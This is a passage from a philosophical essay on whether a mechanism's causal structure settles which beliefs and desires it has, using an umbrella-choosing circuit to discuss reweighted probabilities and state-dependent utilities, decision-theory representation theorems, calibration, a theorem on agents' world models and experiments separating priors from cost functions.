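We could move the umbrella chooser from London to Bristol, or connect it to a forecast of hail, without changing any of its thirteen cells. On each of these views, the register's 0.3 would then be about something else. But the register would still combine with table y in the same way to produce an answer. So even someone who thinks the surroundings play a large part in determining what a belief is about can accept that causal organisation is much of what makes it a belief.

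Stalnaker's account also distinguishes fewer beliefs than we might expect. He takes the content of a belief to be a division of the ways the world could be into those where the belief is true and those where it is false. Beliefs that are true in exactly the same possibilities are therefore the same belief. Stanley objects that there would then be only one mathematical truth, and that everyone would know it, since everyone knows that 0 = 0. Stalnaker has replies, but Stanley does not find them convincing.

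### A science of belief without a privileged program

These tests assume we have settled which program the circuit runs. Schweizer (2012), in *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes*, thinks a science of belief and desire could succeed even if no program is built into the physics of the brain. He keeps the counterfactual requirement for belief but not for conscious experience.

Schweizer's example is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's hypothesis of a language of thought, which treats beliefs and desires as relations to sentences that the brain stores and processes. Schweizer says researchers would need a mapping from these sentences to brain states that meets several conditions. It must predict what a person will say and how the brain will change, follow the causes that neuroscientists find in brains, and leave out things like cosmic rays. The sentences must also fit the objects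 and events around the person. He thinks that if a mapping met all these conditions, it would no longer matter that the program was not intrinsic to the brain.

Such a mapping would help little in choosing labels, since the ordinary and flipped readings of the umbrella chooser agree about every charge and every answer. Schweizer starts from the usual framework, in which beliefs and desires together cause and explain actions, and this framework excludes the flip. Asking the woman what she wants would not replace the framework. Lewis prefers to treat speech at first as one more kind of behaviour to explain, and a woman who always did what she liked least might also say what she least liked to say.

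### Assumptions or definitions?

Armstrong agrees that tests like these rule out some labellings, but he counts the tests among the assumptions that observers have to add. Functionalists reply that observers don't add them, because they are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. Anyone who calls the numbers in table y dislikes, while admitting that the woman reliably pursues whatever the table ranks highest, is, they say, misusing the word "dislike".

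The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither thinks that the brain's wiring contains the tests for what counts as a belief or desire. Lewis separates the definition of beliefs and desires from the empirical claim that human beings have states that fit it. An observer who already speaks our language can use the definition, but one who knew only physics would have to learn it from somewhere, and that is the problem Armstrong is trying to solve.

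A more radical critic might relabel the tests. If "evidence" meant whatever changes table y, the swap would pass the evidence test. Putnam argued similarly about language in general. Any condition we state to rule out strange interpretations is made of words, and those words can be interpreted strangely too. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, explains Lewis's reply and finds it wholly persuasive. Lewis requires that the interpretation meet the condition itself, so it is not enough for a sentence stating the condition to come out true under that interpretation. We state the evidence test in our own language, where "evidence" already has a meaning, so reinterpreting the word does not help the swap pass.

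The functionalist reply is strongest for the satisfaction test. It is hard to see what someone could mean by a desire that never inclined its owner to bring about the thing desired, however favourable her beliefs. The evidence test is nearly as central to our idea of belief, but its claim about desires needs qualifying because of hunger. The speed test looks more like a generalisation about people than part of the meaning of "belief" or "desire", since a creature whose tastes changed every morning would still have tastes.

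Armstrong would add many further assumptions about human beings, such as that a red face and shouting are signs of anger, or that sudden changes in what people want tend to come with personal crises. These may be very useful, but a silicon Martian might want things and never go red, so functionalists can't claim that such assumptions follow from the meaning of "desire". Yet the meaning of the word does not seem to be enough to pick out one labelling in cases like the extra wire. Some philosophers also appeal to what a mechanism evolved to do, and Lewis, in other work, appealed to which properties are the most natural ones for our words to stand for.

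## Can two different sets of beliefs and desires fit every causal role?

The sign flip fails because it implies that a woman pursues what she most dislikes, and the swap has a problem because it lets a weather forecast change what she wants. A rival reading could avoid both faults by jointly adjusting the beliefs and desires it assigns her. Evidence would still change only her beliefs, and her actions would still tend to satisfy her desires. Infinitely many readings of the umbrella chooser meet these conditions.

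### Reweighting the umbrella chooser

An expected utility is a sum of products, each of them a belief times a desire. If we double the belief and halve the desire, the product stays the same. To do this for the whole circuit, let s stand for a kind of weather and a for an act. Then x(s) is the number in register x for that weather, and y(s, a) is the number in the table for that act in that weather. Choose any positive number w(s), a weight, for each kind of weather. The new reading assigns these beliefs and desires:

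belief(s) = w(s)x(s) / Z, where Z = Σ w(s)x(s)

desire(s, a) = y(s, a) / w(s)

Dividing by Z makes the beliefs add up to 1, as probabilities must. The expected utility of an act is then

Σ belief(s) × desire(s, a) = (1/Z) × Σ w(s)x(s) × y(s, a)/w(s) = (1/Z) × Σ x(s)y(s, a)

The weights cancel, which leaves the act's old score divided by Z. Since Z is positive and the same for every act, the same act still has the highest score. The proof doesn't depend on the particular numbers in x and y, so the two readings predict the same choice for every forecast, even if an engineer rewrites the table.

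With a weight of 3.5 for rain and 1 for dry weather, the belief in rain becomes 1.05/1.75 = 0.6:

| | Ordinary reading | Reweighted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Having the umbrella in the rain | 7 | 2 |
| Being without it in the rain | 0 | 0 |
| Having the umbrella in the dry | 5 | 5 |
| Being without it in the dry | 10 | 10 |
| Score for taking it | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Score for leaving it | 7.0 | 4.0 |

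On the reweighted reading, the woman thinks rain is more likely than not. She leaves the umbrella at home because having one when it rains matters little to her.

The reweighting also respects the way a rational person learns. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her belief in each kind of weather by its likelihood, L(s), which is the probability of her evidence in that weather, and then rescale so that the beliefs add up to 1. Reweighting is also multiplication followed by rescaling. The order of the multiplications doesn't matter, so we get the same beliefs whether we reweight first or update first:

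L(s)w(s)x(s) / Σ L(s)w(s)x(s)

Suppose the circuit gains a part that applies Bayes' rule, and the woman sees clouds, which are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. On the ordinary reading, the odds of rain go from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 0.5625. On the reweighted reading, they go from 3:2 to 9:2, a probability of about 0.818. Taking the umbrella now scores 6.1 and leaving it 4.4 on the ordinary reading, compared with 2.5 and 1.8 on the reweighted one, so she takes it on both readings.

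The reweighting even fits the wiring cell by cell, if we put off dividing by Z. A charge that counted as 0.3 in the rain cell of x now counts as 1.05, and the 7 in the rain column of the table now counts as 2. Their product is still 2.1, so neither the product cell nor anything after it needs a new label. A rule that equal charges must have equal meanings everywhere would exclude this, because a charge of seven units now means 2 in one column of the table and would mean 7 in the other. But nerve cells connect with different strengths, so signals of the same size have different effects in different places, and the rule would be hard to apply to a brain.

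Weights other than 3.5 also work. With the right weight, the belief that goes with a forecast of 0.3 can be any number between 0 and 1. A weight of 231, for example, makes the woman 99% sure of rain and reduces the value of having an umbrella in the rain from 7 to about 0.03. But no weight can change a belief of 0 or 1.

### Value that depends on the weather

The umbrella numbers illustrate a known problem in measuring beliefs. It arises when utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane in 1990, and the economist Edi Karni in 1993, were among those who studied it. A recent paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, includes a general version of the proof. Suppose a person's preferences maximise expected utility under some probability function. For any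 other probability function that gives some probability to every state the first one does, there is a state-dependent utility that yields exactly the same preferences. The two probability functions can be very different, and can even disagree about which of two events is likelier, as the two readings of the umbrella chooser do about rain.

This is surprising because some theorems in decision theory seem to rule it out. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, then exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, represents those preferences as maximising expected utility. This doesn't establish that the probability function is the person's set of degrees of belief, because the result applies only to utilities that don't depend on the state of the world, and it takes the expected utility formula for granted. The philosopher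 Lyle Zynda pointed out the second limitation in 2000. His main observation, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, is that the same preferences are consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

An example like Zynda's replaces each probability p with 9p + 1, so an impossible event gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. Rain gets 3.7 and dry weather 7.3, which add up to 11, not 10, so these numbers are not probabilities on any scale. The example also changes the planner, which now multiplies each outcome's utility by the new number and then subtracts the utility once. Taking the umbrella scores (3.7 × 7 − 7) + (7.3 × 5 − 5) = 50.4, and leaving it scores 0 + (7.3 × 10 − 10) = 63. These are nine times the old scores, so she chooses as before.

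One can reply that this only describes her mind on a different scale, as Fahrenheit does for temperature, and so isn't a rival account of it. The philosopher Alan Hájek objected that a function which breaks the laws of probability isn't a probability function. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* makes the stronger argument. A degree of belief is a state of a person, not a number, so 0.3 on one scale and 3.7 on another may record the same state, as long as the rule for combining the numbers changes to match. The paper defends structural realism, on which Zynda's example is only a change of notation.

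The same defence fails for reweighting, because no change of scale reverses which of two events a person thinks likelier. It also fails when we change her beliefs and adjust the planner to compensate. Suppose the woman's degree of belief in any event is the square of its ordinary probability, which makes it 0.09 for rain and 0.49 for dry weather. Her planner scores an act by taking the value of its worse outcome and adding the extra value of the better outcome, multiplied by the square root of her belief in that better outcome. Taking the umbrella scores 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.6 and leaving it scores 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0. On this reading she underrates the chance of every uncertain event, and her appetite for risk exactly compensates.

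Constructivists hold that probabilities are only a convenient way to describe preferences, so they can say that all these readings describe the same woman. Functionalists can't, because they think beliefs are real states that help cause preferences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* suggests that degrees of belief are probably patterns of synaptic connections, which we identify by their normal role in relation to evidence and behaviour. But if "role" means only which changes lead to which others, a reweighted belief plays that role just as well as the ordinary one.

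### When beliefs and desires have the same objects

Reweighting relies on a sharp division between the weather, which has probabilities, and outcomes, which have utilities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did without that division. In his theory, both probabilities and utilities belong to propositions. As Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains, the utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable they are. If A is true in just two ways, A1 and A2, which can't both hold, then

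U(A) = [P(A1)U(A1) + P(A2)U(A2)] / P(A)

Someone who goes for a swim with friends may or may not get cramp, and if she does, she may or may not drown. How much she wants the swim therefore depends on how likely she thinks cramp and drowning are. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied the axioms for Jeffrey's theory, assumed that we can always divide a proposition further in this way. On that assumption, the utility of anything depends on what a person believes.

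Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, set out when such probabilities and utilities exist and how far the preferences fix them. The person must rank every proposition except the impossible one, and the ranking must be continuous in a certain sense. Two further axioms do most of the work:

- **Averaging:** "A or B" must rank between A and B when they can't both be true.
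- **Impartiality:** Suppose A and B are equally good, and we join each with some third proposition C that is better or worse. "A or C" and "B or C" will be equally good just when A and B are equally probable. This test must give the same verdict whichever C we use.

Even a person who satisfies all this may not have a unique set of beliefs. The following change leaves the whole ranking as it was:

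P′(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d)

U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d)

The constants a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. To preserve the ranking, ad − bc must be positive. To keep the probabilities positive, cU(A) + d must be positive for every A. And cU(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

For a small example, consider a walk without an umbrella, and let a = 1, b = 0, c = −1/7 and d = 2:

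| Proposition | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| It stays dry | 0.7 | 10 | 0.4 | 17.5 |
| One or the other | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Before and after, the woman ranks dry weather first, not knowing second, and rain last. The new numbers also obey Jeffrey's formula, because 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 17.5 = 7. She has become gloomier about the weather and keener on dry walks. (In the full theory each row would divide into finer and finer possibilities, and the same formulas would apply to all of them.)

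Her probabilities are unique if her utilities have no upper or lower limit, since cU(A) + d would then be negative for some A unless c were 0. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, distinguishes the two cases geometrically. In one, the preferences fix the probabilities and leave only the zero and unit of utility open, while in the other the transformation above is possible. A post called *Probability is real and value is complex* treats the second case as a two-dimensional space in which probability and value mix. One commenter doubted that anyone uses this space to model agents. The post's author largely agreed, and said much of the post's point was that an agent can have an expected value for everything without having a utility function anywhere. A brain like that would still prefer some things to others, but no part of it would hold its basic desires.

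Jeffrey's theory is more general than Savage's, but its transformation gives a weaker rival interpretation of the umbrella chooser than the reweighting does. The transformation changes the probability of a proposition by an amount that depends on how good the proposition is, and rain is worse without an umbrella than with one. Suppose the woman thinks she is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it. With d = 2 and c chosen to meet the third condition, her new probability of rain is 24% if she takes the umbrella and 67.5% if she leaves it, where before it was 30% either way. On this reading, she would have to think her choice was a sign of the coming weather. But the circuit uses a single register for its belief about rain, whichever act it is evaluating, so the transformed reading doesn't fit its parts. The reweighting fits them exactly, so ruling it out would take a different argument.

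### Giving things the same value in all weathers

Savage's axioms imply that an outcome is worth the same whatever the state of the world, an assumption called state-independence. If we add this assumption, the reweighting fails if the woman cares about something she could have in either kind of weather. Suppose the table also holds a 1 in each column for a bar of chocolate in her coat pocket. On the reweighted reading, the bar is worth 1 on a dry day and 0.29 on a wet one. This violates state-independence, as would any other unequal weights, and equal weights give her the ordinary beliefs.

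But the assumption doesn't apply to anything in the umbrella chooser's actual table because, unlike the chocolate, each of its four outcomes can occur in only one kind of weather. We would have to find something whose value to her doesn't depend on the weather, and to do that we would already need to know a good deal about her desires. The value of many things does depend on the weather. Soup, for example, is nicer on a wet day and ice cream on a dry one. If chocolate were worth less to her in the rain, the assumption would lead us to attribute the wrong beliefs to her.

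Broome raises a deeper doubt about whether outcomes in Savage's sense exist. The value of almost anything, like the swim, depends on what might come of it, so its value partly reflects the person's beliefs. Broome thinks complete possible worlds, which leave nothing open, are plausible candidates for genuine outcomes. But a complete world includes its weather, so none could occur both in the rain and in the dry. Assuming that each world has the same value in both would therefore rule nothing out.

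Savage's method also depends on imaginary gambles. It assumes that a person has preferences among acts that connect any outcome with any state, such as an act that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, though no coin could do this. Jeffrey thought that avoiding such gambles was the main advantage of his theory. The umbrella chooser's table doesn't include them either, so to apply Savage's assumption we have to ask what a woman would choose in situations the table does not cover.

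### Matching the weather

The match between register x and how often it rains, which counted against the swap, might also count against reweighting. A forecaster whose probabilities match the frequencies in this way is well calibrated. On the ordinary reading the woman is well calibrated, and on the reweighted reading she is far too pessimistic:

| Register x, rain cell | Days with rain | Belief, ordinary | Belief, reweighted |
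|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.93 |

On both sets of beliefs, her confidence in rain rises with the frequency of rain, so requiring that she think rain more likely when it is more likely doesn't decide between them. Calibration picks out the ordinary reading only if we require her degrees of belief to match the actual frequencies. That assumes she judges the weather correctly, which is sometimes what we want to find out.

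Suppose a woman is afraid of rain and takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance is above 17%. On one account, she has the usual preferences but takes the odds of rain to be 3.5 times what the forecast implies, so a forecast of 30% leaves her 60% sure that it will rain. On the other, she believes every forecast but dreads being caught in the rain, which has a utility of −17.5 for her instead of the usual 0. Both accounts give the same threshold, 5/29.5 or about 17%, and so the same choice for every forecast.

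Calibration implies that this woman has a strong dislike. It implies the same about everyone with a fear of this kind, because it assumes that a person's beliefs are never systematically wrong. But some people who are afraid of flying overestimate the chance of a crash, while others know the chance quite well and are terrified anyway. Calibration can't be right, because it would place everyone in the first group in the second.

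A looser rule would allow modest errors. If the woman's belief may differ from the frequency by up to 0.05 on days when the register holds 0.3, it lies between 0.25 and 0.35. The weight for rain then lies between 0.78 and 1.26, and the value of having an umbrella in the rain lies between 5.6 and 9.0. These ranges are narrow compared with what reweighting allows in general. The looser rule leaves her desires slightly vague, which seems tolerable, but it still excludes the fearful woman's mistake.

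Calibration raises another problem for reading beliefs and desires off a brain's causal structure, because it depends on the frequency of rain, which isn't in the brain. Suppose an exact copy of the umbrella chooser operates in a town where the odds of rain are always 3.5 times what the forecasts imply. Calibration would give its owner a belief of 0.6 where the original has 0.3. To keep the same choices, we would also have to cut the value of having an umbrella in the rain from 7 to 2. A person's surroundings may reasonably affect what her beliefs are about, but it is much odder for bad local forecasts to reduce how much she values having an umbrella in the rain.

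### Competence at many goals

The umbrella chooser is a poor guide to the weather partly because it decides only one thing. A creature that could succeed at many different tasks would presumably need accurate beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states, where it can reach any state from any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent is given goals that may require many steps in order, and a goal's depth is its number of steps. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve.

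They proved that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability P in its world. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives an agent either-or goals. Suppose a woman must turn left or right as she leaves the house. If she turns left, she succeeds if it rains on at most k of the next fifty days with a 30% forecast of rain. If she turns right, she succeeds if it rains on more than k of them. A competent agent turns whichever way is more likely to succeed. As k rises, she will switch from right to left at about 15 if it rains on 30% of those days, and at about 30 if it rains on 60% of them. An observer can therefore estimate the probability of rain by raising k and noting where she switches. This goal has a depth of 101 (the turn, and two steps for each day), and if the true probability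 is 0.3, the error for a perfect agent is at most 0.065.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The estimates were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the goals got deeper, roughly as the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and, if δ is below one half, to agents that choose partly at random.

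The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains accurate information about the world, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't reveal the model the agent uses to choose. They describe a variant that does, by replacing success in the real world with success as the agent judges it. In that variant, the woman who overestimates the risk of rain would switch at about 30, although it rains on only 15 of the 50 days. The variant assumes, though, that she has a model of the world and acts consistently with it. An observer would also have to know that she was pursuing the stated goal and had no stake of her own in the weather.

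In both versions, the observer knows the goals. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues' method infers the world model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, but an observer of the umbrella chooser has only the policy and some wiring whose labels are in dispute.

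The theorem also requires the agent to have goals that extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. Unlike a human being, the umbrella chooser is close to this case, because it decides about one walk at a time.

Competence alone still does not exclude reweighting. We can say that the woman who switches at 15 is 60% sure of rain on each of those days, and that she values success less the more rain comes with it. She would then make all the same choices for different reasons. To rule this out, we have to assume that she wants success equally whatever the weather, which is state-independence again.

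But the rival reading has to attribute stranger desires to her as the goals get longer. On that reading, each extra rainy day divides the value she places on success by 3.5, so a success that comes with ten rainy days is worth about 276,000 times as much to her as one that comes with twenty. Few people would accept that as a description of anybody. A milder rival, on which she overestimates the odds of rain by only 5%, is much harder to dismiss. It needs a ratio of only about 1.6 between the same two successes.

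## Can experiments on people tell a changed belief from a changed desire?

It is hard to rule out, just by thinking about what people are like, that a woman overestimates the odds of rain by 5%. Psychologists can also run experiments, in which they choose how often each event happens and the penalty for each mistake. They usually describe a task by its prior and its cost function. The prior is how likely each possibility is before the person looks, for instance a 30% chance of rain. The cost function gives the penalty for each possible error, so it takes the place of a table of desires.

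In many such tasks, people do nearly as well as someone who combined the prior, the costs and the evidence perfectly. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, distinguish this finding from the stronger claim that the brain represents the prior and the cost function separately and uses them in many tasks. A person might instead have learned by trial and error what to do in each situation. Someone who represented the prior and the costs separately would be like the umbrella chooser, and someone who learned by trial and error would be like the threshold box.

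### Two games with the same best strategy

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, devised a test that distinguishes a changed belief from a changed desire. In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. Sohn and Jazayeri use the word for different pairs of a prior and a cost function for which the same behaviour is best.

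An experimenter can turn the umbrella problem into a game. In each round the player sees a picture of the sky, takes an umbrella or leaves it, finds out whether it rains, and wins points. In the first game it rains in 30% of rounds, and the points are those in table y. In the second it rains in 60% of rounds, and having the umbrella in the rain earns 2 points instead of 7. These are the numbers from the ordinary and reweighted readings, but here the experimenter actually changes the chance of rain and the points.

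The best strategy in both games is to take the umbrella whenever the sky is more than 1.67 times as likely before rain as before dry weather. This threshold is (0.7 × 5) ÷ (0.3 × 7) in the first game and (0.4 × 5) ÷ (0.6 × 2) in the second.

Now suppose the experimenter switches from the first game to the second without telling the player. If she has learned only the strategy, she has no reason to change it. If she keeps a belief about rain and a record of the points, she has to revise both, and she may revise one sooner than the other:

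| What the player has learned | Belief in rain | Points for an umbrella in the rain | Takes it when the sky favours rain by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 0.3 | 7 | 1.67 |
| New weather only | 0.6 | 7 | 0.48 |
| New points only | 0.3 | 2 | 5.83 |
| Second game | 0.6 | 2 | 1.67 |

A player who learns the new weather first will start taking umbrellas when the sky gives no evidence about rain. One who learns the new points first will start leaving them at home under fairly dark clouds. In either case her behaviour eventually returns to what it was, so the sign that she stores the weather and the points separately is a temporary change in her behaviour.

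### Timing and aiming

Sohn and Jazayeri applied this method to two tasks that researchers had classically explained with Bayesian theory. In interval timing, people judge how long something lasts and then reproduce that duration. In visuomotor rotation, a cursor on a screen moves at an angle to the hand's direction, and people learn to adjust their aim to compensate. The results supported separate learning of priors and costs in the timing task but not in the rotation task.

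So one person may have something like a belief and a desire behind one skill but only a policy behind another. If the result holds up, whether the brain stores beliefs and desires separately depends on the skill.

The rotation result is the less secure of the two. A player would show no disturbance if she revised both records at matching speeds, so that each step that multiplied her odds of rain by some amount also divided the value of the umbrella by that amount. Her threshold would then stay the same throughout. An exact match would be a coincidence, but it would not take a coincidence to make the disturbance too small to notice.

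A passing disturbance doesn't prove separate storage either, because a player with no beliefs or desires can show one. Suppose she only keeps a running average of the points each act has earned. When the sky gives no clue about rain, the averages in the first game are 5.6 for taking the umbrella and 7.0 for leaving it, so she leaves it. In the second game, leaving it earns only 4.0 on average. Her record for leaving it falls, and when it drops below 5.6 she starts taking the umbrella. Then her record for taking it falls too, towards 3.2, and she goes back to leaving it.

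An experimenter can guard against this by multiplying all the points in the second game by 1.75. The averages under that sky are then 5.6 and 7.0 in both games, so this player would have nothing to relearn. But the correction doesn't work exactly for other skies.

### Working back from behaviour

Most studies do not switch games on people. They record behaviour and look for the prior and the cost function that would produce it. Acerbi and colleagues describe why this can fail. A Bayesian observer has a prior, a cost function and a likelihood, which gives the probability of a sensory signal for each possible state of the world. For a state s, we can multiply these three by φ1(s), φ3(s) and φ2(s) respectively, and the observer will give the same answers as long as

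φ1(s) × φ2(s) × φ3(s) = c

for some positive constant c. The reweighting of the umbrella chooser is the case in which φ1 is the weight w, φ3 is 1/w and φ2 is 1.

Researchers avoid this problem by limiting the shapes that the three functions can take. In Acerbi and colleagues' own model, the penalty for an answer depends only on its distance from the truth, measured on a scale that allows for how the senses work. This again assumes state-independence, now for errors, and so rules out reweighting, because a weight would penalize the same error more at some true values than at others.

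Even with this assumption, recovering a person's prior can be difficult. Acerbi and colleagues simulated an interval timing experiment in which the durations ranged from 494 to 847 milliseconds in one condition and from 847 to 1,200 in the other. They began with a typical observer, with a prior and costs they had chosen, and looked for other observers who would give nearly the same answers. With 500 trials in each condition, they recovered the prior's average fairly well, but their estimate of the prior was considerably too narrow. This happened because noise in the senses was confused with noise in the movement of the hand, since either can scatter a person's answers.

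They then compared four versions of the experiment. When they assumed that a separate test had measured the noise in the hand, they could recover the priors quite reliably, and this version had a 79% chance of beating the other three. Running 1,000 trials in one condition helped only slightly, and making people care more about exact answers made the results considerably worse. The width of the cost function was hard to recover in any case. Acerbi and colleagues advise caution about earlier claims, made without independent checks, about which costs people use in timing tasks. The difficulty of recovering costs makes the switching method more valuable, since it doesn't depend on fitting a cost function to steady behaviour.

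The second simulation, which concerned how people judge speed, gave better results. Earlier work had inferred that people expect things to move slowly, and that this expectation matters more when low contrast makes an image harder to see. Acerbi and colleagues could recover this prior and most features of the sensory noise without major errors. So whether we can infer a prior from behaviour depends on the task.

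Behaviour can also fail to separate two parts of a person's beliefs. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) describes a trade-off between how uncertain a person's prior is (σ0) and how noisy the person's senses are (σ). In a simple Bayesian model, the best estimate is a weighted average of the expected and sensed values, with a weight of σ0² / (σ0² + σ²) on the sensed value. Suppose someone expects a duration of 700 milliseconds and senses 800. The estimate is 750 whether σ0 and σ are both 50 or both 100. Only the ratio of σ0 to σ has much effect on behaviour. Fixing either σ0 or σ at its true value made the other much easier to recover.

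Sometimes a better experiment can tell a prior from a cost. Suppose a man slides a puck towards a target 100 centimetres away and on average stops it at 96. He may believe that targets tend to be nearer, or he may be saving effort. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) report in a conference presentation, *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, that data from several levels of perceptual uncertainty can resolve this kind of confusion. A prior matters more when the view is poor. If the man's prior centres on 60 centimetres with a standard deviation of 15, and his view of the target has a standard deviation of 5, he will aim at about 96. If the experimenter blurs the target until his view also has a standard deviation of 15, he will aim at about 80. If he is only stopping 4% short to save effort, he will still aim at 96.

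This works because the penalty for effort depends on how hard he pushes, not on where the target really is. If the penalty for an error could also depend on the target's true position, a reweighted reading would predict the same pushes as a changed belief at every level of blur.

### What the training taught

With these methods, an experimenter who shows people durations between 494 and 847 milliseconds usually assumes that they learn to expect durations in that range. An experimenter who awards points for accuracy assumes that people want the points.

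*Task-oriented Bayesian inference in interval timing* gives a reason to doubt the first supposition. People tend to reproduce a duration as longer after long durations than after short ones. The usual explanation is that they have learned a prior. But in four experiments, this bias depended on the range of durations people had reproduced, not the range they had only perceived. The most recent reproduction also updated the prior, but the most recent perception did not.

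Such a prior is an odd kind of belief, because it reflects what the person did as well as what the world was like. It also makes a metamer experiment harder to design. The same behaviour is best under two pairs of prior and cost function only if the player learns the prior that the experimenter intended. If she learns a different one, switching between the pairs may change which behaviour is best given what she has learned. She might then adjust her behaviour, and the experimenter could mistake this for evidence that her brain stores the prior and the cost function separately.

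The points raise a similar difficulty, because a player may be bored, want to look clever, or mind getting the cartoon figure wet more than the lost points would justify. Acerbi and colleagues write that, to get a definite answer, researchers assume that people adopt the penalties built into the reward system, or use measurements from other conditions or experiments. For example, an experimenter can teach someone how often it rains in one game and then announce new points. A player with a separate belief about rain can adapt at once, but one who learned only a strategy has to learn a new one.

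### The reweighted player

Suppose the tests go well and a player shows a clear disturbance after the switch, in the direction that we would expect if she learned the new weather first. We can still describe her by the ordinary reading or by one that multiplies her odds of rain by 3.5:

| Stage | Ordinary belief in rain and value of umbrella in rain | Reweighted belief and value | Threshold on both |
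|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 0.3 and 7 | 0.6 and 2 | 1.67 |
| After learning the weather | 0.6 and 7 | 0.84 and 2 | 0.48 |
| After learning the points | 0.6 and 2 | 0.84 and 0.57 | 1.67 |

Both readings predict the whole disturbance, round by round. On both, her odds of rain first rose by a factor of 3.5, and then the value of the umbrella in the rain fell by the same factor. The readings differ only in where she started. An experiment of this kind can therefore tell a changed belief from a changed desire without establishing how strong the belief was.

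A more determined rival might say that her belief stayed at 0.3 all along, and that the value she put on an umbrella in the rain rose from 7 to 24.5 and then fell back to 7. This account also gives the right thresholds. But the first change happened because she saw more rain, so her desires would be responding to the frequency of an event while her beliefs were not, which fails the evidence test. The experimenter can test this further by changing only the weather for one group of players and only the points for another.

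State-independence is also easier to defend in the game than in the street, because a point adds the same amount to the final score whether the cartoon sky was wet or dry. On the reweighted reading, the player would have to value a point won in a rainy round at less than a third of a point won in a dry one. Someone could have such a preference, but it is much stranger than liking soup on wet days. If we assume that a point is worth the same to her in every round, we know what she believes about the rain in the game. To conclude that she has the same habits of belief about real weather, we would also need to know that she uses the same store in both places.

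### Desires as predictions

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, treats a prior and a cost function as the same kind of thing, whereas everything so far assumes they are different. It belongs to a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts the signals that reach it and tries to reduce the mismatch. The brain can do this by revising the prediction, which is perception, or by moving the body until the prediction comes true, which is action.

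*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes how predictive accounts of the brain explain motivation. On these accounts, a hungry rat expects not to be hungry later, so it expects to press a lever, and this expectation makes it press. Friston, Van de Cruys and the philosopher Andy Clark write that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Supporters call this picture of the mind, which contains no drives or goals, a desert landscape.

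It is easy to write any set of desires as predictions. We take the exponential of each utility and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

P(o) = exp(U(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(U(o))

| Outcome | Value in table y | As a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, without the umbrella | 10 | 94.6% |
| Rain, with the umbrella | 7 | 4.7% |
| Dry, with the umbrella | 5 | 0.6% |
| Rain, without the umbrella | 0 | 0.004% |

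The logarithms of these probabilities are the old values minus about 10.06. At a forecast of 0.3, the average logarithm is −4.46 for taking the umbrella and −3.06 for leaving it. Leaving it scores 1.4 higher, as before. Scored this way, an agent that acts to make its predictions come true therefore makes the same decisions as the umbrella chooser.

But in this circuit only the name has changed. If table y is a belief about what will happen, it is a very inaccurate one. When the forecast is 0.9 every day, the woman carries her umbrella and usually walks in the rain, but she still gives a 94.6% chance to dry walks without an umbrella. No forecast changes these numbers, so under the evidence test they are desires, whatever we call them.

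Active inference could do away with desire altogether only if one state could serve as both belief and desire, and Yon and colleagues argue that no state can. A person reaching for a mug needs to represent both that her hand is at her side and that she would like it to be round the mug. Active inference explains the reach by a strong prediction that her hand is already round the mug, which her reflexes then make true. For the prediction to survive, the brain has to give less weight to sensory signals that contradict it. In these models, more weight for the prediction means less for the evidence, so a prediction that is working as a desire can't also be a belief that responds to evidence.

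People, however, can watch their movements as they make them, and they correct a reach partway through when something unexpectedly disturbs it. Yon and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with a brain that ignores the evidence until the movement is over. They accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but deny that this is true of every level.

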